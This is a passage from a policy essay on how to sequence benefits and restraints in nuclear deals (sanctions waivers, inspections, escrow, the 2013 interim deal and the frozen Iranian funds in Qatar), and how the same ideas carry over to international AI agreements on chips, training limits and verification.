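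The banks were cautious partly because governments could easily reverse the relief. Suppose a bank would earn 8 on a loan to an Iranian company if the relief lasted, but lose 60 if sanctions returned before the company repaid it. The bank should refuse the loan if it thinks the chance of sanctions returning is above about 12 per cent. A new president's power to cancel a waiver protects the provider, but it may also make the waiver worth little to the recipient even while it is in force.

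The negotiators anticipated some of this. The US and the EU promised to publish guidance on which transactions were legal, to avoid policies specifically intended to obstruct normal trade, and to consult Iran if another nuclear-related sanction blocked the promised relief. These promises could make the rules clearer, but banks could still worry about the next American election. The US also mainly lifted sanctions on foreign companies, so most American business with Iran remained illegal, and foreign banks still had to keep their Iranian business separate from their American business.

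When relief comes slowly, the recipient remains exposed after the day of the exchange. Iran had disabled the Arak core before the waivers took effect, while the trade and investment it expected in return would take years to build up. The two sides could also honestly give different accounts, with Washington pointing to sanctions it had lifted and Tehran to loans that had not arrived.

A provider could reduce the problem by giving some benefits that don't depend on the confidence of private companies, such as fuel or access to the recipient's own frozen money. These are harder to take back, so the provider would bear some of the risk that a waiver leaves with the recipient.

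### What inspectors learn

Information is the clearest example of a concession that can't be taken back. A recipient can expel inspectors and move its equipment, but it can't erase what they learned. Inspection, usually treated as a way to check restraint, is also a step in the deal, and the recipient may bear most of the risk.

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this risk explains many failures to limit weapons. A deal needs enough monitoring to catch a cheat, which they call the transparency requirement. Under what they call the security requirement, monitoring must not reveal so much military information that the monitoring state would rather attack, or build up its own forces, than keep the deal. If catching a cheat takes more monitoring than is compatible with security, no deal is possible, even if both states would prefer one to an arms race.

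In their model, a state that tries to build a new weapon succeeds in a given period with probability *λ*. Monitoring reveals the attempt with probability *τ*. The state will refrain from cheating if

*δ*[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ *δλG* − *k*

Here *S* is the gain from the deal, which a cheat can lose, *G* is the state's gain from having the weapon rather than being punished, *k* is the cost of the attempt, and *δ* is the value today of receiving 1 next period.

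The two requirements can conflict, because the more valuable the weapon is, the more a state must reveal to prove that it isn't building one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that *δ* is 0.99, *λ* is 0.2, *S* is 10 and *k* is 1. Monitoring must then catch an attempt at least 37 per cent of the time if *G* is 30, and at least 62 per cent of the time if *G* is 40. Suppose also that any monitoring better than 50 per cent would reveal enough about the state's defences to make an attack attractive. With everything else fixed, a deal is possible in the first case but not in the second.

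Iraq is their starkest case. It had suspended its programmes to build weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors, and the United States took this as a sign that it was hiding weapons. Almost all the obstructed visits involved sites connected to Saddam Hussein's security. The office that had concealed the weapons programmes also guarded Saddam, so inspectors could not investigate the concealment without learning how he was protected. He had reason to fear this, because Washington was helping Iraqis who wanted to overthrow him and the CIA had placed people in earlier inspection teams.

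Coe and Vaynman conclude that without this conflict Iraq would have accepted full inspections and the 2003 war would not have happened. This goes further than the evidence, because a US government already trying to remove Saddam might have found another reason to continue after the inspectors were satisfied. But the case still shows that refusing an inspection is weak evidence of a hidden weapon.

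The evidence from the 1920s and 1930s makes a useful comparison because the same powers limited large warships but failed to limit armies and air forces. Large warships took years to build, and spies could watch them from outside a shipyard. A factory for civilian aircraft, however, could switch to bombers, and only inspectors could check whether it had. Britain resisted such inspections partly because they would have revealed how small its military stocks had become.

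The United States at first proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections for the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, then decided that it couldn't accept the same inspections at home. The United States and the Soviet Union narrowed inspectors' access before signing the treaty in 1987. At one missile factory, a sensor would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of other missiles.

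The arms races in these cases account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. The cases are therefore important, but Coe and Vaynman don't claim that fear of inspection caused all of that spending. Because they chose the cases themselves, we can't tell how often the problem prevents a deal in general.

Their model may even understate the recipient's risk. In the model, a recipient that ends inspections returns to the military position it would have had without them, but real inspectors keep what they have learned. Some of that knowledge goes out of date, since a government can move equipment or change its guards' routine, but it can't easily move an underground plant. A recipient that fears attack should therefore treat the lasting part of the disclosure as a loss it has already suffered when deciding whether to take the next step.

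The state being monitored also has reason to ask for monitoring that collects no more than the provider of benefits needs. Coe and Vaynman suggest a third party that reports only whether the state has complied, though both sides must trust it to keep everything else secret. The IAEA filled this role in the 2015 deal, under rules to protect confidential information. Iran also allowed devices that measured enrichment automatically and seals that reported their condition electronically. Both could provide specific information without an inspector walking through the plant. But Iran also gave inspectors regular access to Natanz, because a seal can't detect work in an undeclared room.

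## Escrow

In the 2015 deal, outside inspectors checked Iran's restraint, but the providers kept control of most of the benefits and could cancel them later. Escrow gives a third party control of the benefit as well. The provider gives it up before the recipient acts, the recipient acts before receiving it, and both rely on the third party to complete the exchange.

### The five parts

Suppose the provider in the worked example pays 60 for fuel worth 100 to the recipient, and the recipient must dismantle a plant in return. The table shows how an escrow account would handle the payment.

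| Part | What happens | Fear it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Deposit | The provider pays 60 into an account it cannot draw on | The recipient's fear that the provider will change its mind or run out of money |
| Custody | A third party, the custodian, holds the money | The provider's fear that the recipient will take the money and keep the plant |
| Release condition | The two sides write down the fact that triggers payment | The recipient's fear that the provider will add new demands |
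| Finding | Inspectors report whether the fact is true | Each side's fear that the other will judge its own case |
| Payment or refund | The custodian pays for the fuel if the recipient meets the condition by a deadline, and otherwise returns the money | The recipient's fear of waiting for ever, and the provider's fear of stalling |

If the custodian and the inspectors do their jobs, neither side has to trust the other. Once the provider has deposited the money, payment requires nothing more from it, so the recipient can dismantle the plant without relying on the provider's goodwill. If the recipient does nothing, the provider gets its money back and loses only what it could have earned on it in the meantime.

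A deposit would have helped with the Agreed Framework, where oil arrived late because KEDO could not always pay for it. But Congress would have had to vote for the money before North Korea froze anything. Escrow moves the provider's domestic debate over funding to the start, which protects the recipient but could also prevent the deal.

Escrow also works only for things that someone can hold. In 1994, a custodian could have held the money for Ukraine's reactor fuel, but not Russia's promise to respect Ukraine's borders. A recipient that mainly fears attack therefore gets little from escrow, however well the parties design it.

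### Promises, frozen assets and hostages

Escrow prevents a provider from deciding later whether to hand over the money, as it could if it kept the money and only promised to pay.

Frozen assets differ from escrow, even though a bank in a third country often holds them. The money already belongs to the recipient, and the provider's sanctions stop the bank from paying it out. The provider has deposited nothing, so it has nothing to get back if the recipient cheats. When it permits the recipient to use the money, it gives up leverage rather than cash, and it can usually withdraw that permission until the recipient has spent the money.

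In 1983 the economist Oliver Williamson used the word *hostage* for an asset that a party puts up to back its promise and loses if it breaks the deal. A recipient paid in advance might place gold worth 60 with the provider. If it then skipped its restraint, it would save 60 but lose the gold, so the gold could replace the outside value that the earlier example needed. An escrow account differs from a hostage because it holds the benefit that the two sides are exchanging, rather than a separate asset that gives one side a reason to comply.

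Hostages can also compensate a party that has been cheated, and offering one may show that a party means to comply. But a provider holding gold as a hostage has a reason to invent a breach so it can keep the gold. Williamson's answer was to choose a hostage that the giver values highly but the holder has little use for.

### Why two distrustful parties need a third

Computer scientists have proved that two parties who distrust each other cannot guarantee a fair exchange on their own. A swap of digital files between Alice and Bob, for example, is fair if neither can get the other's file without giving their own. *Fair Exchange*, by Pagnia, Vogt and Gärtner, credits the proof to Even and Yacobi in 1980.

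Suppose Alice and Bob have a method of exchanging files that is always fair. At some point, one message from Bob must complete Alice's copy of his file. Bob doesn't trust Alice, so he will send that message only if he already has her file. But then he can stop before sending it, and he has both files while she has only her own, so the method isn't always fair. The same argument applies if Alice sends the last message.

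The proof assumes that each file is worthless unless complete and that neither side can take its file back after the exchange. It also assumes that messages can take any length of time, so Alice can't tell a cheat from a slow connection. In the proof, fairness depends only on who ends up with which file, so any later business that a cheat might lose doesn't count.

Setting a deadline doesn't solve the problem. Garbinato and Rickebusch (2010) studied a model with limits on timing and again found no solution unless the participants can identify a party they all trust in advance.

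Some of the other assumptions need not hold for states. States can divide oil into shipments and may have later agreements to lose, so they sometimes complete an exchange without a custodian. The proof rules out only a guarantee, and even ten small rounds did not provide one in the worked example.

The comparison is weaker on the recipient's side. A trusted party can collect both files, check them and pass them on together, but it can't hold restraint, such as the dismantling of a plant, so someone has to inspect that where it happens. Pagnia and colleagues point out that one trusted party can check the items while another carries out the exchange. In a nuclear deal, a bank can therefore hold the money without any nuclear expertise.

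They also argue that only the trusted party should be able to revoke an item, because a party that could revoke its own might complete the exchange and then undo its side. The United States can revoke its own sanctions waivers, so they don't meet this condition.

Some methods use the trusted party only if something goes wrong, an arrangement that *(Im)possibility of Safe Exchange Mechanism Design* also examines. Pagnia and colleagues give two rules for ordering the steps in these methods. The first is that an item's owner should wait for the other side to act if the trusted party can deliver the item without the owner. A provider whose money is already in escrow can therefore wait, because the custodian can make the payment. The second is that the owner should send the item first if the trusted party can take it back, so a recipient can safely go first if a custodian could return what the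 recipient handed over.

A party can use the check itself to cheat. Alice might supply a test for Bob's file that secretly sends her a copy and then reports that the file failed. A provider that chose its own inspectors could similarly learn all it wanted about a site and then withhold the promised benefits. The recipient therefore has another reason to ask for independent inspectors who report only whether it has met the condition.

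### When inspectors make mistakes

Suppose inspectors pass a recipient that cheated with probability *p* and fail one that complied with probability *q*. The benefits are worth 100 to the recipient, restraint costs it 60, and a cheat bears none of that cost. Complying then pays at least as well as cheating if

100(1 − *q*) − 60 ≥ 100*p*

This simplifies to *p* + *q* ≤ 0.4. The two kinds of mistake weaken the incentive equally, since one rewards cheating and the other fails to reward compliance.

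| Chance that a cheat passes (*p*) | Chance that a complier fails (*q*) | Expected gain from complying | Expected gain from cheating |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 30 | 10 |
| 0.30 | 0.10 | 30 | 30 |
| 0.10 | 0.35 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 30 | 90 |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | −50 | 10 |

The last two rows show what can happen when a release condition is vague. In June 2026, a US official said Iran would have access to frozen money as long as it engaged "productively" in talks (Berker, 2026, *US, Qatar discuss mechanism for release of frozen Iranian funds*). Officials could apply that condition generously or harshly, depending on politics in Washington. If their decision has nothing to do with what Iran does, a cheat and a complier are equally likely to pass. When both pass 90 per cent of the time, *p* is 0.9 and *q* is 0.1. When both pass 10 per cent of the time, *p* is 0.1 and *q* is 0.9.

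In either case *p* and *q* add up to 1, so generosity doesn't solve the problem. Increasing the benefits to 150 would raise the limit on *p* + *q* from 0.4 to 0.6, but no finite benefit would raise it to 1. The parties need a condition that compliers meet more often than cheats do.

A penalty of 50 for failing the inspection would also raise the limit to 0.6. But an honest recipient would sometimes be penalized by mistake, and would refuse the deal if *q* were above about 0.27.

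A right of appeal can strengthen or weaken the incentive to comply. Suppose any recipient that fails can ask for a second inspection, and the two inspections make mistakes independently. If *p*, the chance that a cheat passes, starts at 0.1 and *q*, the chance that a complier fails, starts at 0.25, the appeal changes them to 0.19 and about 0.06, so their sum falls from 0.35 to about 0.25. If *p* starts at 0.25 and *q* at 0.1, the sum rises to about 0.45 because cheats get a second chance to pass, and the recipient no longer gains by complying. An appeal is therefore most useful where inspectors tend to be too strict.

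### The 2013 interim deal

Iran and six world powers made payments depend on unusually precise conditions in the Joint Plan of Action, the interim deal they reached on 24 November 2013. Iran agreed to pause much of its nuclear programme for six months from 20 January 2014 while the two sides negotiated a longer agreement. In return, the powers eased some sanctions and let Iran use $4.2 billion of its own money held abroad. The United States Institute of Peace's *White House* (2014) reproduces the US government's payment schedule.

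| Date in 2014 | Payment ($ million) | Total so far ($ million) | Specific condition |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| 1 February | 550 | 550 | |
| 1 March | 450 | 1,000 | Iran has completed half of the required uranium dilution |
| 7 March | 550 | 1,550 | |
| 10 April | 550 | 2,100 | |
| 15 April | 450 | 2,550 | Iran has completed all of the required dilution |
| 14 May | 550 | 3,100 | |
| 17 June | 550 | 3,650 | |
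| 20 July | 550 | 4,200 | Iran has fulfilled all its commitments |

Every payment also depended on the IAEA confirming that Iran was keeping to the deal. The largest was only 13 per cent of the total, so the United States and its partners gave up little leverage at any one time. By the first day, Iran had to halt its most sensitive enrichment, to nearly 20 per cent, and it received its first instalment 12 days later. But it got some sanctions relief on the first day, once the IAEA had confirmed that it was carrying out its commitments.

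The two dilution payments had the clearest conditions. Iran had to dilute half of its stockpile of gas enriched to nearly 20 per cent, or roughly 104 kilograms, and inspectors could measure how much it had diluted. Its deadline was 20 April, five days after the second payment was due, so it had to finish early to be paid on time. The two payments made up about a fifth of the money, and the rest depended on a broader judgement about Iran's performance.

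The IAEA was solely responsible for verifying the nuclear steps. The powers and Iran also set up a commission that met at least monthly to deal with problems and refer decisions to senior diplomats. The United States therefore could not simply announce its own finding about the uranium.

The arrangement had the release conditions and independent findings of escrow, but custody was much less independent because the United States still controlled the money. The money came from Iranian oil sales and sat in foreign banks, and the first instalment came from Japan. OFAC, the US Treasury office that enforces sanctions, called the money "Restricted Funds" in its guidance on the deal and promised to enable Iran to use it. If Washington had kept its restrictions in place, Iran could not have forced the banks to pay.

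Both sides carried out the plan. The Arms Control Association reports that all eight payments were completed and that Iran finished the dilution on time. According to a US government summary in Iran Watch's *Summary of Understandings Related to the Implementation and Extension* (2014), the United States and the IAEA also judged that Iran had kept its commitments.

The parties then extended the deal. By November 2014 Iran had received another $2.8 billion and, among other steps, had turned 25 kilograms of its more highly enriched uranium powder into fuel plates for a research reactor. From then until June 2015 it received $700 million a month. Monthly payments could have rewarded stalling, but the limits on Iran's programme stayed in force, so the other side also benefited from each extra month.

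Released money did not always reach Iran. According to the Arms Control Association, there were reported difficulties in moving part of the first five payments to Iranian banks, and it was unclear how much remained to be transferred. A careful release condition would therefore specify where the money must arrive as well as when the custodian must release it.

The interim deal is good evidence that measurable conditions and small instalments can work together. It is weaker evidence about custody, because the United States never tried to stop a payment. Both sides also wanted a larger agreement, so each had a reason to keep its commitments even without the instalments. And the money at stake was small compared with the roughly $100 billion in Iranian foreign reserves that stayed blocked or restricted.

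### The $6 billion in Qatar

The $6 billion in Iranian funds moved to Qatar in 2023 is a better test of custody. South Korea had bought Iranian oil, but American sanctions kept Iran from using the payment. The Biden administration issued a waiver that let the money move to Qatar as part of a deal to free five American prisoners. According to Mint's *US, Qatar explore release of $6 billion in frozen Iranian funds*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report, Iran could spend it only on humanitarian goods.

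Iran freed the prisoners that September. In October Hamas, an ally of Iran, attacked Israel, and the Biden administration blocked the money in Qatar. The United States may have had a strong political reason to do so, but the reason was not a dispute over the prisoners. Iran had already completed its side of the exchange and could not reverse it, and having a third country hold the money did not protect Iran when the United States changed its mind.

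The same $6 billion was at issue again in the Islamabad memorandum of June 2026. Under a plan Washington discussed with Qatar, Iran's central bank would order food, medicine and other humanitarian goods, and Qatar would pay for them from the account. Mint reports that the arrangement would give the United States more information about Iran's purchases and more leverage over its continued use of the money. The memorandum promised to make the funds fully available, but the day after signing it, Trump wrote that Iran would get "no money, not ten cents".

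On 29 June President Pezeshkian told a senior cleric about a plan to release half of the $12 billion in Iranian funds held in Qatar, and said that work on it was still under way. Translations differ in how certain he sounded. *Qatar to release $6 bn in frozen assets amid US talks* (Business Standard, 2026) says the money "will be released", while *Iran says $6B of its funds in Qatar 'should be released'* (Abushamala, 2026) has "should be released".

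Qatar said the next day that it had not transferred the $6 billion to Tehran and that the 2023 terms still applied, according to Sky News Arabia's *6 مليارات دولار.. قطر تكشف مصير أموال إيرانية مجمدة*. That doesn't quite settle whether Iran had received anything, because under those terms the money could buy humanitarian goods for Iran without ever reaching Tehran. But the US official's denial to the New York Post, which Vesti Kavkaza's *Iran has not yet gained access to 6 bln dollars of assets* also relays, covered all frozen funds. It is therefore fairly safe to conclude that Iran had received nothing from the account by the end of June. The memorandum collapsed a week later, and in November Iran was still asking for its frozen assets.

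### A custodian under the provider's power

A custodian protects the recipient only if it will pay even when the provider tells it not to. Qatar is a separate state and has often mediated between the two governments. But it hosts a large American air base, and its banks need access to dollar payments, so it had strong reasons to comply when Washington wanted the account closed.

We can add this risk to the worked example. Let *c* be the chance that the provider blocks a payment even though the inspectors have passed the recipient. Complying now pays at least as well as cheating if

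(1 − *c*)(1 − *p* − *q*) ≥ 0.6

With perfect inspectors, the recipient has an incentive to comply as long as the chance of a block, *c*, is below 40 per cent. If *p* and *q* are both 0.1, that limit falls to 25 per cent. Better inspections therefore can't make up for a custodian that is likely to give in. One block in Qatar isn't enough to estimate *c*, but an Iranian negotiator would find it hard to assume that *c* was small.

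### Splitting control

The two governments could open an account that pays only when both sign. This would protect the recipient no better than having no escrow, because the provider could refuse to sign after the recipient has disarmed. They could instead appoint three custodians and require two of them to approve a payment. *Optimistic Fair Exchange with Multiple Arbiters* (2010) considers a similar division of authority for digital exchanges.

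Suppose each custodian has a 30 per cent chance of giving in to the provider, independently of the others. The chance that at least two give in is about 22 per cent. If the parties instead split the money equally among three separate accounts, the recipient would still lose 30 per cent of it on average, although the chance of losing everything would fall to about 3 per cent. But all three custodians may depend on the same dollar payment system, and three are no safer than one if a single American threat would stop them all.

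The default also matters, because if two of the three custodians must approve a payment, the provider can block it by persuading two of them to delay. The contract could instead require payment ten days after a favourable IAEA report unless two custodians object. This borrows from snapback, under which sanctions returned unless the Security Council acted to stop them. Payments would then be harder to block, even when the report was mistaken.

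### Neutral custody

Iran and the United States used a more neutral custodian in January 1981 to end the Tehran embassy hostage crisis. The United States moved frozen Iranian assets to an account at the Bank of England in the name of Algeria's central bank. After Algeria certified that the 52 American hostages had left Iran, the bank released the money.

The release condition was easy to check, and the exchange took place within hours of the transfer. A disarmament deal might leave money in an account for years, giving a new president time to threaten the custodian. The provider could reduce that risk by signing the necessary sanctions waivers in advance, as the United States did in 2015, and by giving the custodian written protection from later penalties. A future government could still revoke both, but doing so would break a public commitment to a third state as well as to the recipient.

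A provider may also distrust a neutral custodian. A bank in China may be safe from American pressure, but Washington may suspect that it would pay Iran without a favourable finding. The impossibility result requires a party that everyone trusts, and two rival states may not agree on one. They could instead choose a custodian that each distrusts a little and give it only one tranche at a time, so that neither loses much if the custodian betrays it.

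### Putting the restraint in escrow

The recipient can also put its own side of the exchange in escrow. Suppose it ships enriched uranium to a third country, which promises to return it if the provider fails to deliver the benefits by a fixed date. The provider gains immediately, because the recipient no longer has the material to make a bomb. The recipient could then go first under the second rule of Pagnia and colleagues.

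The condition for returning the uranium could be fairly clear, because anyone can read an official notice that a government has restored sanctions. By contrast, proving that a state has no secret plant may take years of inspections. The parties would still need to decide whether a small new sanction counted.

The custodian would find uranium much harder to return than money. It would be sending bomb material to a state in the middle of a nuclear dispute, and the provider might threaten the custodian or stop the ship. The provider might also reject any custodian that seemed willing to return the uranium. Holding the uranium in the recipient's territory under IAEA seal avoids the shipping problem, but the recipient could then break the seal and take it back at any time.

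In November 2026, Araghchi ruled out sending Iran's uranium abroad. After what happened to the $6 billion in Qatar, Iran had reason to doubt that a foreign custodian would return the uranium over American objections. Even a custodian that kept its word could return only the uranium it held, not the months in which Iran might have enriched more.

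## Which AI benefits and restraints can be staged

Nuclear negotiators could seal a reactor, load uranium onto a ship or leave money in a foreign bank. An AI agreement would involve some similar things, mainly chips and data centres, but it would also involve software and knowledge, which people can copy and nobody can take back.

### What researchers have proposed

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) sorts the possible benefits into three groups. A state whose companies lead in AI could share the resources for developing it (such as chips, data and skilled staff), access to finished systems, or the money those systems earn.

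People want to share AI's benefits for different reasons. Some hope to help poorer countries grow, and Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2025), in *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework*, warn that billions of people could otherwise miss out. Others want those countries to be able to build their own technology. The third motive is foreign policy, since a leading state could offer benefits in exchange for other governments accepting limits on dangerous AI.

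Dennis and colleagues suggest tying benefits to compliance with safety rules, but they don't say which comes first. A state could get access to a model on the day it signs, after the inspectors' first visit, or after a year of good reports. In each case, the benefit would depend on compliance. They recommend some immediate steps, such as paying for internet infrastructure and AI tools in health and farming, partly to build trust for more ambitious sharing later. These steps resemble the small practice bargains that Schelling recommended, except that the recipient gives nothing in return.

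*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) also proposes a staged benefit, in which AI companies commit early to donating profits that they could earn only through an economically transformative breakthrough. Such a promise costs them little until the profits arrive, when it becomes expensive. When OpenAI, which began as a non-profit, set up a company to take investors' money in 2019, it capped their returns, with anything above the cap going to the non-profit. By early 2025, it was reportedly planning to drop this structure to attract investors, as Dennis and colleagues note. A recipient offered a share of future profits would therefore have reason to ask for something sooner.

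The conditional treaty that Scholefield and colleagues recommend is more specific about the timing of restraint, because government institutes would evaluate large models at intervals during development. The paper presents benefit-sharing and trade as the most promising incentives but sets no date for either. It also describes a proposal by Robert Trager and others in which an international body would certify states that met safety standards, and certified states would restrict trade in AI products with the rest. A state would therefore have to comply before it got full access to the market.

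The benefits also suit some states much better than others. Scholefield and colleagues say the treaty would need both the United States and China to be effective, but they expect shared technology to attract mainly states that are not at the forefront of AI. A state without leading AI companies would give up a future possibility, much as Libya did. China would limit a working industry, and it has less use for foreign models because it builds its own. Dennis and colleagues mention sharing benefits with a rival mainly for a future in which the United States is extremely dominant, and they expect such sharing to be harder politically.

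### Benefits that help the recipient cheat

The table compares seven benefits, and the speeds in it are approximate. With hosted access, the provider runs a model on its own computers and the recipient uses it over the internet. Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model.

| Benefit | Can the provider deliver it in instalments? | Can the provider withdraw it? | Does it help the recipient break the deal? |
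|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model access | Yes, by month, user or model | Within minutes | Somewhat, because the model can assist AI research until access ends |
| Cloud computing | Yes, by the hour | Within minutes, but the recipient keeps any model it has trained and copied | Yes, unless the provider can spot and stop large training runs |
| Exported chips | Yes, by shipment | Only future shipments and support | Yes, for as long as the chips work |
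| Local data centre | Partly, by building or batch of chips | Within minutes if the provider controls the machines remotely; otherwise only future supplies | Yes, if the recipient can take it over |
| Model weights | Only by releasing weaker models first | Never | Yes, permanently |
| Revenue share | Yes, in any amount | Only future payments | Indirectly, because money can buy chips and hire staff |
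| Staff training | Yes, by course or group | Only future courses | Slowly but permanently |

North Korea couldn't make plutonium from fuel oil, but a state that receives AI chips can use them to train the models it has promised not to train. This makes the last round of a deal harder to secure. In the worked example with ten equal rounds, the recipient needed at least 6 at stake outside the exchange. Suppose the benefits are chips, and each shipment adds 2 to what the recipient would gain by breaking the deal. By the tenth round, it would gain 20 from the chips and save 6 by skipping its last step, so it would need at least 26 at stake outside the exchange.

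Sharing technology can cause trouble even if the recipient isn't planning to cheat. Dennis and colleagues cite models of AI competition in which sharing narrows the gap with the leader and draws a state into a race it would otherwise have avoided.

Unlike chips, hosted access can supply some of the outside value itself, if it continues after the last round and the recipient would lose it by defaulting. If the recipient valued this continued access at 6, that would be enough to complete the original ten-round deal.

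The recipient may see the same arrangement as a trap. Dennis and colleagues warn that a country could come to rely on foreign AI for its economy and public services, and the provider could then threaten to cut it off over an unrelated policy. A sudden withdrawal could also leave the country worse off than if it had never had access. The recipient therefore has reason to ask for chips, weights or training, which the provider can't take back, and the provider has reason to offer monthly access instead.

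A revenue share may be easier to agree on. The recipient keeps whatever the provider has already paid, and the money does little to help the recipient break a training limit unless someone will sell it chips or computing time.

Dividing the benefits into instalments is also harder than it looks in the table, because many of them are useful only in combination. Chips are worth little to a country that lacks the electricity, internet connections or engineers to use them. If the chips arrive in the first round and the power supply in the sixth, the provider bears the cost of five rounds while the recipient gets almost nothing. A small working data centre, with staff trained to run it, would make a better instalment than a tenth of the chips for a large one.

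### Restraints that leave the capability in place

| Restraint | Can the recipient do it in instalments? | How quickly can it undo the step? | What happens to its capability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training run above a limit | Yes, by lowering the limit | At once, though a new run takes time | It keeps everything |
| Declaring its chips | Yes, by site | It can move the chips but can't withdraw the information | It keeps everything |
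| Putting chips under monitoring | Yes, by data centre | Within hours, by expelling inspectors or disconnecting equipment | It keeps everything, but cheating in secret is harder |
| Moving chips abroad | Yes, by shipment | When the host returns them or it finds replacements | It loses control of the chips |
| Destroying chips | Yes, by batch | When it buys or makes new ones | It loses the chips but keeps the knowledge to use others |
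| Limiting research | Partly, by topic or laboratory | At once | It keeps what it knows but learns more slowly |

A pause in training is the restraint most like the freeze at Yongbyon, and a state could end it even faster. North Korea needed weeks to restart its plants. A state that has paused AI development keeps its chips, engineers and code, and can use the chips for other work during the pause.

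The lower a limit on training is, the less time a recipient would need to break it. The international proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review would start to regulate models at between 10²¹ and 10²⁵ calculations in training. A data centre with 5,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, would reach 10²⁵ in about 58 days, 10²⁴ in under six days, and 10²¹ in about eight minutes. Inspectors who came once a month could catch the 58-day run in progress, but they might learn of the shorter ones only after the recipient had the model.

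A pause still benefits the provider for as long as it lasts. But a provider that exports chips in exchange for a pause can't get them back if the recipient ends it, which the recipient can do within hours.

Moving or destroying chips reduces what the recipient can do, and both steps can easily be done in batches. But the recipient also loses the use of those chips for medicine, business and everything else the agreement was never meant to limit.

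### What inspectors could check

A restraint can serve as a condition for releasing a benefit only if inspectors can verify that the recipient has carried it out. Counting chips is the simplest case. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, conclude that inspectors could start immediately by visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure none leave. Inspectors could also watch the recipient destroy a batch of chips and check the serial numbers against its declaration.

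This requires the recipient to let foreigners into its data centres. Chips could instead prove their location remotely, by measuring how long signals take to travel to servers around the world. But the recipient would need new chips or an added processor, and anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could make it appear to be somewhere else.

Counting declared chips doesn't rule out undeclared ones. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips from the factory rather than searching for secret data centres, because few companies make the chips and many small sites can work together on one model. Scholefield and colleagues rate customs and financial records as the most feasible way to verify an agreement, followed by satellite and other remote sensing, then inspections, and finally devices built into chips.

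Inspectors would find it much harder to show that known chips have not trained a large model. One method is to account for every hour of the chips' time. Over 90 days, the data centre in the example could perform about 1.6 × 10²⁵ calculations. If inspectors confirmed what the chips were doing for 90 per cent of that time, the remaining 10 per cent would be enough for a training run of about 1.6 × 10²⁴ calculations. That would rule out a run of 10²⁵ at this site, but ten such sites working together could have hidden one.

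Inspectors could check the declared work by repeating part of it on other computers and comparing the results. The recipient would want to know that those computers wouldn't leak its models, and the provider would want to know that they hadn't been rigged. The two sides would so need a data centre that both trusted, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". They also doubt that measurements such as power use would be enough for inspectors to identify a training run if a well-resourced state were trying to disguise it.

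They are more hopeful about slowing the connections between chips. A group of 128 chips, for instance, could have fast links to one another and very slow links to everything outside. It could still answer users' questions efficiently, since text takes up little space, but it couldn't efficiently join a large training run, which has to move far more data. This would probably take only minor changes to existing equipment, and inspectors wouldn't need to see any code.

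*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six methods that could each provide separate evidence. Three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. The others rely on equipment: security features inside the chips, devices that read the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The methods that rely on people need little preparation, although nobody knows how well they would work. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the equipment until researchers make substantial progress on it.

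For a deal signed soon, the methods that are ready may be too weak to trigger large payments. In the escrow example, the chance of passing a cheat and the chance of failing a complier must total no more than 40 per cent. If whistleblowers missed half of all cheats and wrongly accused one complier in ten, the total would be 60 per cent, which is too high.

Adding more methods helps only partly, because it catches more cheats but also fails more compliers. If a second method is equally accurate and independent, and an alarm from either one stops the payment, a cheat passes only 25 per cent of the time, but a complier fails 19 per cent of the time. The two error rates add up to 44 per cent, and a third such method brings the sum just below 40. In practice, inspectors would presumably investigate an alarm before stopping a payment, which should reduce the number of payments stopped wrongly.

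Limits on research are harder still. The methods Baker and colleagues study apply to thousands of chips running for months, and the paper deliberately excludes smaller work. A few researchers testing a new training method might need far fewer chips. Inspectors would have to rely mainly on interviews and informants, and would struggle to tell banned research from permitted research even if they knew about both.

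Better verification could also give the provider more to offer. Baker and colleagues note that the United States restricts exports of advanced chips to whole countries, which blocks harmless uses along with military ones. If inspectors could check how a buyer used its chips, the United States could sell to countries it now refuses. Until then, a provider has to trust the recipient's promise about how it will use the chips.

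### Money and chips in escrow

Money for an AI agreement could go into escrow, like money for reactor fuel. Nobody can deposit a portion of future AI profits, because those profits don't exist yet, but a provider could deposit shares in AI companies instead. Dennis and colleagues discuss a fund that would own such shares and distribute the dividends internationally. A custodian could hold the shares and pay out dividends after each favourable inspection, so the recipient's income would grow with the industry. However, the shares might lose value if the agreement limited those companies.

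The provider could also pay for a data centre in a third country. The host would let the recipient use its chips over the internet as long as inspectors found that the recipient was complying. The recipient could move some of its own chips there as its side of the bargain. The host could cut the recipient's computing time by a tenth for a small violation and restore it later, which is much easier than returning a tenth of a shipment of uranium.

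But the host would need software updates and spare parts, probably from the provider's companies. If the provider threatened to withhold them, the recipient could be in the same position as Iran after its money moved to Qatar. The recipient could also use the data centre to train a model, copy the model home and then break the agreement. Chips lose much of their value as better ones appear, so a recipient that got its own chips back after three years would recover less than it gave.

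### Chips that need a licence to run

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) examines a more ambitious idea, a proposed device called a flexHEG. Each AI chip would come with a second processor that could report what the chip had done and enforce rules on what it did next. Both would sit in an enclosure designed to disable the device if someone tampered with it.

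One proposed feature is an operating licence, without which the chip won't run. In a staged agreement, the licence could last for 90 days, and inspectors would visit before it expired to report whether the recipient had complied. If so, the custodian would send a digitally signed renewal, the second processor would check the signature, and the chip would keep working for another 90 days. If no renewal arrived, the chip would stop working when the licence expired.

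A licence that shuts a chip down unless it is renewed would make exported chips much safer for the provider to deliver early. If a chip lasts five years, a recipient that defaulted just after a renewal would get about 5 per cent of the chip's working life before the shutdown. The recipient could also put its own chips under licence. A pause would then be harder to lift, because the recipient would have to defeat the lock as well as decide to resume.

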